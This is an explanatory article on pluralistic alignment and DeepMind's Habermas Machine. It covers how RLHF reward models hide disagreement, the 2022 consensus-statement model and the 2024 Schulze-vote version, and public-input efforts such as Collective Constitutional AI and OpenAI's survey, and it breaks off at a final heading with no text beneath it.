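# The Habermas Machine and pluralistic alignment

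## From one typical user to a group: the consensus model of 2022

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that reads the written opinions of people who disagree and writes a statement the whole group might endorse. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in the journal *Science* in October 2024 and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. It is part of pluralistic alignment, a line of research on designing AI systems to serve people with different values instead of one assumed typical user. Much of its method dates from 2022, when an overlapping team at DeepMind trained a language model to write what they called consensus statements. They were reacting to a way of tuning such models based on the assumption that everyone wants roughly the same thing.

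### How ratings hide disagreement

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Developers usually make it more useful through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people will like a text. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single right answer.

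Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. If 60 per cent of raters prefer X, the fitted gap is about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40. The gap is the same whether everybody finds the answers nearly equal, with a slight edge for X, or 60 per cent love X and the rest find it offensive. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) makes the same criticism, that disagreement only shrinks the margin between two answers and nothing in the model marks the question as contested.

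*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters disagree, a reward model with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit any scores ranks answers by Borda count, the average chance that a rater prefers an answer to the others on offer. This eighteenth-century voting rule tends to favour answers that many people find acceptable, but it can still neglect a minority's needs. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training pushes the chatbot to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information about how to pay for college.

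Recruiting more raters does not fix this, because a single comparison contains so little information. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that it omits the rater's reasons and the strength of the preference, and doesn't show whether the preference is a private taste or a view of the public good. Halpern and colleagues explain that with one comparison per rater, nobody can tell an indifferent population from one split evenly into opposing camps. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to distinguish them.

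### What would count as pluralism

Serving people whose values differ can mean several things, and the usual terms for them come from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). A question from the 2022 experiments can illustrate the differences: should we lower the speed limit on roads?

An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable answer, or a synthesis of them all. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.) Somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a badly drawn window produces false balance. A steerable model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user requests, such as a road-safety campaigner's. It may stereotype that perspective, and somebody has to decide which perspectives it should refuse. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as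 the population would, so if 30 per cent of people would say yes, it says yes 30 per cent of the time. That suits a simulated opinion poll better than a customer-service desk, and it also reproduces harmful views in proportion.

Ordinary tuning seems to reduce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured how far models' answers lay from survey answers in several countries, on a scale where zero means identical distributions. For US respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 before tuning to 0.53 after it for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma. GPT-3's distance hardly changed, and on a personality questionnaire it fell after tuning, though the team was unsure whether its two GPT-3 versions made a fair before-and-after comparison. A year later, in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025)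 again found that current instruction-tuning reduces pluralism.

The roadmap also describes ways to test for pluralism, including the jury-pluralistic benchmark. This benchmark takes a defined set of people, records or estimates how each would score an output, and combines the scores with an explicit formula. Sorensen and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2022 consensus model as an example and reuse its formula. The benchmark is pluralistic because it keeps each juror's judgment separate until the last step. The output can still be a single text, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods built for diversity stop being plural if they end by reducing several acceptable alternatives to one target.

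### Scores or rankings

How to combine the jurors' views is an old problem. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many views into one decision, goes back to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applied it to AI. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued that the central task is to find principles people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality. He considered three ways to do this. The first is to look for values that most societies already share, such as human rights. The second is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The third is to use social choice theory to combine individual views fairly.

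The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* treats aggregating welfare and aggregating preferences as separate topics. The welfare tradition uses cardinal scores, which measure how much each person likes an option, and a social welfare function combines them into one score for the group. This method takes account of how strongly people feel, but it requires one person's 6 to mean the same as another's.

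In ranked voting, people give only their order of preference. A social choice function then turns these rankings into one collective choice, as the Habermas Machine would later do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* illustrates a problem with combining rankings using three voters. One ranks the options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so every option loses to another by a majority. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that look undemanding.

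Gabriel doubted any system that collects preferences and sums them as it runs, because people's preferences are inconsistent and an unreliable guide to what they want, and because plain maximisation ignores how benefits are distributed across a group. Gabriel contrasted this "aggregationist" approach with a "democratic" one, in which people arrive at principles through discussion and voting. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further. They reject summed preferences as the target altogether and propose that people negotiate the standards each AI system should meet in its role. The 2022 model is aggregationist in its mathematics, but it starts from reasons that people have written out and returns a text they can reject, which is more than a pairwise comparison allows.

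### Building the 2022 model

For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues wrote 152 debate questions about British public affairs and used Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, to generate 3,500 more. They removed by hand the questions that were nonsensical, too technical or likely to attract extremist replies, which left 2,922. They then recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into 746 groups of four or five.

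In each round, the members of a group had five minutes to separately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The language model received the question and three to five of the opinions, and wrote 16 candidate statements, with the opinions in a new random order each time.

The next step was a personalised reward model, which predicts how one person would judge a candidate statement. It takes the question, that person's written opinion and one candidate, and returns a number. With five opinions and 16 candidates, it makes 80 predictions. A social welfare function combines the five numbers for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest group score goes to the participants. They rate it from 1 to 7 for both agreement and quality.

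Those ratings also supplied the training data. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned the writing model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the candidates would keep taking different stances. They trained the reward model on 10,434 pairs of statements that the same person had rated more than a point apart on agreement. They ran the cycle of writing, rating and retraining twice.

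Participants rated every statement twice, and the team discarded the ratings of people whose answers were too inconsistent, about a third of those in the training rounds. The precaution looks wise given *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which questions whether raters' answers are preferences at all. In its experiments, dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But discarding ratings also meant that a pluralistic system learned nothing from the judgments of a third of its training participants.

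### The formula and a worked example

The welfare function has one adjustable setting, alpha (α), which fixes how much the group score suffers from inequality. For n people with predicted scores u₁ to uₙ it reads:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean, which economists call the utilitarian rule. As α rises, low scores weigh more heavily. At infinity, only the lowest score matters. This rule is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare. When α is 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the formula becomes the nth root of the product of the scores, known as the Bernoulli–Nash rule.

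Suppose five people score three statements from 1 to 7 (the figures are invented).

| Statement | Three members each give | Two members each give | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 5.4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 3.4 | 1 |

The utilitarian rule picks A, which pleases three people greatly but disappoints two. The Rawlsian rule picks B, which nobody loves but everyone scores at least 4. C never wins, whatever the value of α. A, the majority's favourite, still wins when the rule gives equality a little weight. At α = 1 it leads B by 4.99 to 4.57, at α = 2 the two are almost level, and B leads just above that.

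### What the participants preferred

Bakker and colleagues ran most of their tests with the utilitarian rule. As measured by average agreement, groups preferred the system's statements more than 70 per cent of the time over those of a Chinchilla model that was prompted but not fine-tuned. The advantage over the same fine-tuned model without the reranking step was smaller but statistically significant.

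Win rates can make a modest gain look large. About half the rounds on familiar topics were divisive, with members on both sides of the original question. In those rounds, the full system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with 40.8 per cent of the time. Chinchilla prompted without examples did so 33.8 per cent of the time. Because the prompted models dated from 2022, the margin is weak evidence of how the method would perform against a current one.

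The team also compared the system with people by having each member of a four-person group rate three machine-written statements alongside the other three members' opinions. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time, or 59.5 per cent on topics unlike those in training. However, the participants had written those opinions to express their own views, and nobody had asked them to look for common ground.

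Bakker and colleagues also ran a more searching test of whether the statements reflected the group's opinions, since the model might only have learned to write pleasant, inoffensive prose. In some rounds they withheld one or two of the five opinions from the model without telling the participants. People whose opinions were withheld rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower than people whose opinions were included (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), while ratings of writing quality barely differed. The content therefore depended on whose opinions the model received, which is the best evidence in the paper that it was doing something pluralistic. Half a point is still a small difference on a seven-point scale, which suggests that much of each statement's appeal did not depend on whether the reader's own opinion had been included.

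### Why the welfare function made no difference

In the last experiment, which tested alpha, Bakker and colleagues had the system choose statements under the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian rules, and participants rated the results. If alpha worked as intended, the statement chosen under each rule should have scored best on that rule's own measure, but none did. Only one difference was statistically significant, and it was the opposite of what was expected. The utilitarian choices got higher ratings from the least satisfied member than the Rawlsian choices did.

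With these groups and candidates, changing the rule had no measurable effect on how satisfied people were. The rules can still select different statements, as A and B show, and reranking still helped, since reranked statements beat unranked ones. Bakker and colleagues suspect that their utilitarian choices already raised the lowest ratings, leaving little for a more egalitarian rule to improve. This is plausible, as a change to the example shows. Suppose the model had also written a statement that all five people scored at 6. Its mean and minimum would both beat those of A and B, so every value of alpha would select it. Sixteen drafts from one model, all based on the same few opinions, may often include a statement like that, especially when the group hardly disagrees.

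The reward model may be part of the explanation too. It learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so it could learn the differences between that person's scores but not their overall level. If the two dissenters in the example had scored every statement 3 points higher, their preferences among the statements would be the same. The means would all rise by 1.2, so the utilitarian rule would still pick A. But the minimums for A and B would become 6 and 5, and the Rawlsian rule would switch from B to A. Finding the worst-off member requires comparing levels between people, and Bakker and colleagues assumed that their scores allowed this. The null result therefore doesn't settle whether a well-measured Rawlsian rule would protect dissenters better. The Habermas Machine of 2024 avoided this problem by combining rankings, which stay the same when all of one person's scores rise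 by the same amount.

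## The Habermas Machine of 2024: how it combines opinions and whom it represents

The Habermas Machine keeps the two parts of the 2022 model, a writing model and a personalised reward model. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) replaced the welfare function with an election and let participants criticise the winning draft. In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part in their experiments.

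### One round, step by step

Groups of about five people spent roughly fifteen minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. As in 2022, they began by writing their opinions in private. These averaged 65 words and usually included reasons. Each participant interacted only with the machine, an arrangement known as caucus mediation.

The writing model, a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, then produced 16 candidate group statements. A much smaller reward model scored every candidate for every participant. The system turned the scores into one predicted ranking per person, used a voting rule called the Schulze method to combine the rankings, and kept the winner. It repeated this process several times to give participants several winners to compare.

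Participants then rated and ranked the statements, and the same voting rule picked a winner from their actual rankings. Each participant wrote a private critique of the winning statement. The machine used the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write new candidates, and ran new simulated elections among them. Participants ranked the revised statements, and finally chose between the winning first draft and the winning revision.

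Every statement that a group adopts has therefore won two elections. The first is simulated, using the reward model's predictions of participants' preferences. In the terms of *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the machine infers these preferences instead of eliciting them. In the second election, participants vote, but only on statements that have already won a simulated one. They never see the other 15 candidates from each simulation. Someone whose views the reward model predicted wrongly can vote against the result and criticise it, but can't bring back a discarded draft they would have preferred.

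### Why the team moved to rankings

In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay by much of the same team, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for preferring rankings to the earlier welfare functions. Scores are hard to compare between people, a problem already met in 2022, and combining them may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

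The earlier example of five people and three statements illustrates both points. Three people rank the statements A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs, and A wins because it beats both B and C by 3 to 2.

The utilitarian rule also picked A, but participants can change its result by exaggerating. If the two dissenters claimed to like A at only 1 instead of 3, and B at 6 instead of 4, the mean for A would drop to 4.6, the mean for B would rise to 5.4, and B would win. The same exaggeration would not change the result under the Schulze method, which uses only the order of each person's preferences. For the same reason, sincere strong feelings don't affect the result either. If the dissenters really rated A at 1, and the majority liked it only slightly more than B, at 6 against 5, the utilitarian rule would choose B, but A would still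 win the ranked vote by 3 to 2. Critics have since called this feature majoritarian.

Sometimes no option beats all the others. For example, nine voters might prefer X to Y by 7 to 2, Y to Z by 6 to 3, and Z to X by 5 to 4. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winning side in its narrowest win. The chain from X to Z through Y has strength 6, while Z's direct win over X has strength 5. X's direct win over Y has strength 7, while the chain from Y to X through Z has strength 5, so X is elected.

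Tessler and colleagues chose the method for its independence of clones, which means near-identical candidates can't split the vote. Suppose the model had written A three times in slightly different words, and each of the three majority members ranked a different version first. If only first choices counted, C would win with two votes, although three of the five people rank it last. In pairwise comparisons, each version of A beats C by 3 to 2, and one of them wins. This property matters a great deal when one language model writes all 16 candidates from the same few opinions.

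### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants then saw one statement from their mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

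The mediators were paid amateurs, and this experiment had no critique phase, so it shows only that the machine writes a somewhat more popular first draft than a motivated novice. A professional mediator would normally ask questions and revise. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the mediators' statements, and participants tended to favour longer statements. Their higher endorsement of the machine's statements remained after the team controlled for length.

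A panel of 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than an amateur's, and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They also thought the machine's statements sounded less like the writer's own opinion. But they saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two measures closest to pluralism. The article's summary page lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages with these raters, which is hard to reconcile with the detailed results.

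The evidence that participants' critiques mattered is stronger. In three further cohorts, totalling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it. To check, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then compare statements the machine had written with and without those critiques. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements written with their critiques.

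### Who changed their minds

Participants also rated how far they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high" before and after the deliberations. The team measured group agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side and the percentage on the other. In a group of five, a 3 to 2 split scores 20 and a 4 to 1 split scores 60, so one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points. In the three main cohorts, agreement rose by about eight points on average, which is equivalent to one person switching in about every five discussions. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

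Reading other people's views didn't have this effect by itself. A further 372 participants rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. These groups also skipped the critique phase and so spent less effort on each question, which makes the comparison imperfect. However, an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, and those rounds had no critiques either. The convergence may therefore come from the joint statement, whether a person or the machine writes it.

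To estimate how much of the minority's view got into the group statement, Tessler and colleagues converted each text into a list of numbers with a language model and placed it on a line running from "disagree" to "agree". They calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques. A plausible explanation is that the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision meets some of those objections.

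These weights describe where a text falls on a single line, so they can't show whether it includes a minority's reasons. The line is also a rough guide to people's views, since participants' positions on it explained about 41 per cent of the variation in their agreement ratings.

Minorities gained influence over the wording, but people's opinions tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. If people had switched sides at random, majorities would have shrunk more often than they grew, since they had more members to lose. Tessler and colleagues found no relationship between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority. That counts against simple exposure as the cause, but it doesn't show that good arguments persuaded the minority members.

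### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a more representative test, the team recruited 200 people with help from the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies. As a group, they matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. The sessions did not include expert testimony or fact-finding, which real assemblies normally have.

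Participants endorsed the statements about as much as before, and group agreement rose again. Because all groups had the same questions, the team could also see whether opinion moved in one direction across the whole assembly. It found some evidence of such a shift on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The evidence was weaker for national pride, the minimum wage and net zero, and views on Brexit did not move.

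Shifts like these would be worrying if the language model's own political leanings had caused them. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between statements that leaned towards "agree" and groups that moved that way. But the test covers only leanings that show up on their agree–disagree line. They also report no parallel assembly without the machine, so it is hard to tell how much the groups would have moved anyway.

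### Three places where fairness can fail

Tessler, Evans and colleagues divide the problem of fairness into generation, ranking and aggregation. Generation comes first because voters can only choose among the statements the model writes. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates among its 16 drafts but had no special mechanism for making them diverse. Independence of clones stops copies of a statement from hurting that statement's chances, but it can't add one that a minority would have wanted and the model never wrote.

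Ranking can fail if the reward model predicts some people's preferences less accurately than others'. The essay gives the example of people who write in non-standard English, for whom language models' predictions may be less accurate. Each of them formally has one vote in the simulated election, but the predicted ranking used as that vote may be wrong. The essay proposes showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, or having the system ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain.

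Aggregation is the easiest part to inspect because the rule is explicit and a designer can replace it, for example with one that gives minorities more power. It is less clear how much that would change in practice. When the team removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. That election combines the reward model and the voting rule, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the Schulze method. In the 2022 experiments, switching between welfare functions made no measurable difference.

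The quality of the predictions probably matters more. The team's reward model has only 1.4 billion parameters, but it did better than a large general-purpose model that was only given instructions, because it was trained on people's actual preferences between statements. Since so much depends on this model, unequal errors in its predictions are perhaps the most serious of the three risks. The 2024 results show how groups fared on average, which can hide predictions that are regularly wrong for the same kind of person.

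### Agreement, or agreement about the disagreement

Tessler and colleagues argue that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, so looking for common ground doesn't have to conflict with pluralism by smoothing differences away. People may endorse the statement as the fair outcome of a fair process, including a form of "settled disagreement", and use it as a starting point for later decisions. The follow-up essay gives a possible form for such a statement, in which the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y.

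This is a reasonable defence of the aim, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Participants reported whether they personally agreed with a statement, and someone can fully agree that the group is divided over the voting age without having changed their own view on it. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly calls the result "underdetermined", because the 2024 tests can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model found a framing that everyone could accept.

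At a public talk in February 2025, described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), a questioner asked Tessler whether the system fosters reasoned argument or merely refines existing agreement. Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" and acknowledged that it loses the emotional cues and personal bonds of a face-to-face meeting. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg have argued that trust in the system may rest on a mistaken impression of objectivity, because its designers' choices about ranking and tuning shape the outcome.

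### What nobody had tested

The 2024 experiments assumed that people wrote what they believed. The simulated election uses rankings, which offer some protection against exaggerated scores, but the reward model predicts those rankings from what participants write. The writing model depends on the same text, so a participant who pretends to hold an extreme view might pull the candidates towards it and distort their own predicted ballot. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) raises this possibility and describes the machine's robustness as "not fully tested", though it notes that other participants' critiques may offer some resilience. Tessler, Evans and colleagues call for adversarial testing, since people may learn to manipulate the system with practice.

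Groups of more than five were untested too. A modern language model can process a thousand opinions at once, but the essay warns that optimising for endorsement in a group that large might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process among clusters of tables. This would make the intermediate steps easier to check, but a minority spread evenly across the tables might be outvoted at every one.

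Chinchilla dates from 2022, and it is unclear whether the findings hold for current models. As of December 2026, no direct replication seems to have appeared with newer models, in another country or in larger groups. The closest technical work is *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025), which tested a prompted version of the machine, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on three cases from the original data. It estimated how badly each statement fitted the least satisfied member, so lower scores are better. The prompted machine scored 9.67, against 2.87 for the paper's own method, which builds a statement piece by piece while checking how it suits that member. However, that method optimises the same measure used to judge it, and no human rated the statements.

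In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) kept the Schulze election but had AI agents write and rank the statements on people's behalf, using a recent Gemini model. When they replaced the Schulze method with another way of combining the same rankings, the winning statements were rated almost as representative. This fits the suspicion that the exact voting rule matters less than the statements and rankings it is applied to, although the judges were language models.

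Experiments with people have tested other kinds of AI help, with mixed results. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to small-group discussions. Those who had first thought the issue through with a chatbot had better discussions than those who had reflected alone or not at all, especially in groups that disagreed. The effects were fairly small, about 0.3 standard deviations.

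Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three discuss for five minutes how to divide real money between charities. In the larger of their two studies, with 675 participants, an AI facilitator did not significantly increase consensus compared with having no facilitator. People still preferred the facilitated discussions, mostly because they felt more inclusive, but participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. The study is a good reason not to treat participants' approval of an AI mediator as proof that it included everyone, although a live chat about money differs greatly from the Habermas Machine's use of private opinions to write a group statement.

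*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in South Korea that came closer to caucus mediation. The experiment placed 96 people in groups of three seniors and one junior, with the junior in the minority. In one version, an AI system paraphrased the junior's private messages and passed them on without revealing who had written them. The juniors took part more but were less satisfied and felt less safe. The seniors tended to discount messages that seemed to come from a machine, so the juniors felt ignored even when the group had received their views.

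## Public input to AI governance, and software that speaks for citizens, 2023–2026

The statements that groups endorsed in the Habermas Machine experiments had no effect outside them. During the same years, other teams asked members of the public how AI systems should behave, and in one case a company trained a model on the answers. Organised processes in which members of the public deliberate or vote on how AI should behave or be governed are known as alignment assemblies. The name comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco. According to its *Alignment Assemblies*, the organisation's partners have included the AI company Anthropic and Creative Commons, which wanted advice on the use of openly licensed work in AI training.

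The researchers involved knew each other. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) lists the members of a discussion forum that began in March 2023, including Bakker and Gabriel of DeepMind, Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project, and Tyna Eloundou, who later worked on OpenAI's public survey.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

The assembly with Anthropic used a training method called Constitutional AI, which replaces some human ratings with a list of written principles called the constitution. A language model is given a principle and two answers, and picks the one that fits the principle better. These choices are used to train the final model, much as human raters' choices are in RLHF.

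In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues let the public supply the principles. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which their survey company could not track. They excluded people who had never come across generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They asked participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

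Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The team supplied the first 21 statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that training could not meet, such as a request that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.

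Under a simple majority vote, a large group could outvote a small one on every rule. Huang and colleagues therefore sorted participants by voting pattern, which produced two groups, one much larger than the other. They scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share agreeing in one group by the share agreeing in the other. They set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. If the large group were twice the size of the small one, a rule backed by everyone in the large group and 60 per cent of the small one would have 87 per cent support overall. It would score only 0.60 and fail, while a rule backed by 86 per cent of each group would score 0.74 and pass.

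*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still calls this a kind of majority rule, which is partly fair. Multiplying the groups' shares of agreement protects a minority that votes together, because the sorting can identify it as a group. It gives little protection to a minority scattered across both groups. If a tenth of each group objects to a rule, the rule scores 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) and goes into the constitution.

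Finally, the researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as training instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### What the public's rules changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one Anthropic had written for its Claude models. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than warned against bad.

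The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public model showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was relatively large for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

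Despite the public's input, the public model's answers to questions from US opinion surveys were two to three percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's demand for impartiality. In the terms of the 2024 roadmap, the model these Americans had voted for was less distributionally pluralistic.

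None of the tests directly measured whether the model obeyed each principle. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for models trained on a constitution. The team also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which is much of the difficulty in a real dispute. The statements themselves caused little dispute. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points, whereas the DeepMind team had looked for questions likely to divide people.

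### OpenAI's survey and the newer assemblies

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples instead of proposing rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right answer may be a matter of values, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

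People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure is hard to assess because the ranking model had been trained on human preference data, which OpenAI acknowledges probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec.

Researchers and a reasoning model drafted changes to close the gaps. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside, but nobody asked the participants whether the drafts matched what they had meant. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, which makes the survey useful for correcting a default. It left their disagreements, the main concern of pluralistic alignment, for later research.

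Stanford University has used a slower format that gives people time to learn about the subject. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado deliberated in October 2025 on proposals in Colorado's law on automated decisions, with control groups. Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI) describes another forum, in which representative samples from the US and India discussed how AI agents should behave. Outside organisations had checked the briefing materials for balance.

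The newest exercise seems to be a small one at six universities, which let students help make their rules on AI, as described in People Powered's *Who Should Decide the Future of AI?* Other efforts in 2026 have mostly been proposals. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies part of international AI governance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a global citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments.

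### Where the Habermas Machine would fit

No AI developer or assembly appears to have used the Habermas Machine to set rules for AI. Palomo Hernández wrote in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that only the machine's designers had used it, in their own experiments.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people contribute | Votes and short statements | Rankings of model responses, with reasons | Opinions, rankings and critiques |
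| Who writes the result | Participants, with researchers editing | OpenAI's researchers and a reasoning model | A language model |
| How views are combined | Agreement multiplied across two groups | Search for shared preferences, then internal review | Ranked vote |
| Do participants vote on the final text? | Only on the separate statements | No | Yes |
| What the result affects | The training of a model | OpenAI's rules for its models | Nothing outside the group |

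The Habermas Machine could supply one step of such a process by helping a group write a rule, which a developer would then have to use in training. A statement that the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y may describe people's views well, but as a training instruction it doesn't specify what the model should do about Y. Polis statements are easy to turn into instructions, but they don't include the reasons behind them.

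### What makes a good representative

All these processes take time, which limits how many decisions each person can join. Jarrett, the third author of the *Science* paper, led a study of whether software could take part for them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines a digital representative as a language model trained to take part in a group decision in place of a particular person.

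In a general model of group decisions, each person has preferences over the possible outcomes, and a social choice function picks the outcome that should follow from them. To reach that outcome, the group needs a procedure, or mechanism, written τ. At each step, each person responds to the current state, such as a draft statement, with an action, such as a critique. The mechanism turns the state and the actions into the next state, and the last state is the outcome, ω. A person's behaviour, π, is the probability of each action they might take in each state. In the Habermas Machine, the states are the question, the draft and the revised statement, and the actions are people's opinions and critiques.

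A digital representative substitutes an imitation, π̃, for the real behaviour. The obvious target is a clone, which would produce every sentence with the same probability as the person. Jarrett and colleagues find this too strict in one way and too lax in another. It is too strict because spelling and turns of phrase don't matter if the mediator would write an equally acceptable statement without them. But checking replies one at a time is also too lax, since small errors can grow as each draft feeds into the next. They therefore compare what happens at the end:

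difference(π, π̃) = max L( E[Q(ω) | π, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

Here Q gives each participant's payoff from the outcome, E averages over the ways the process might run, and L measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are. The maximum is taken over every mechanism and payoff function considered. A result of zero means people can expect to do as well with representatives as they would in person. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the result is zero for every clone. It can also be zero for representatives that are not clones if some features of the wording never affect payoffs.

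Under this definition, though, if a mechanism ignores somebody, any text will represent that person perfectly. Taking the maximum over many mechanisms offers some protection against this problem, but the experiments used only one.

### Replacing people's critiques

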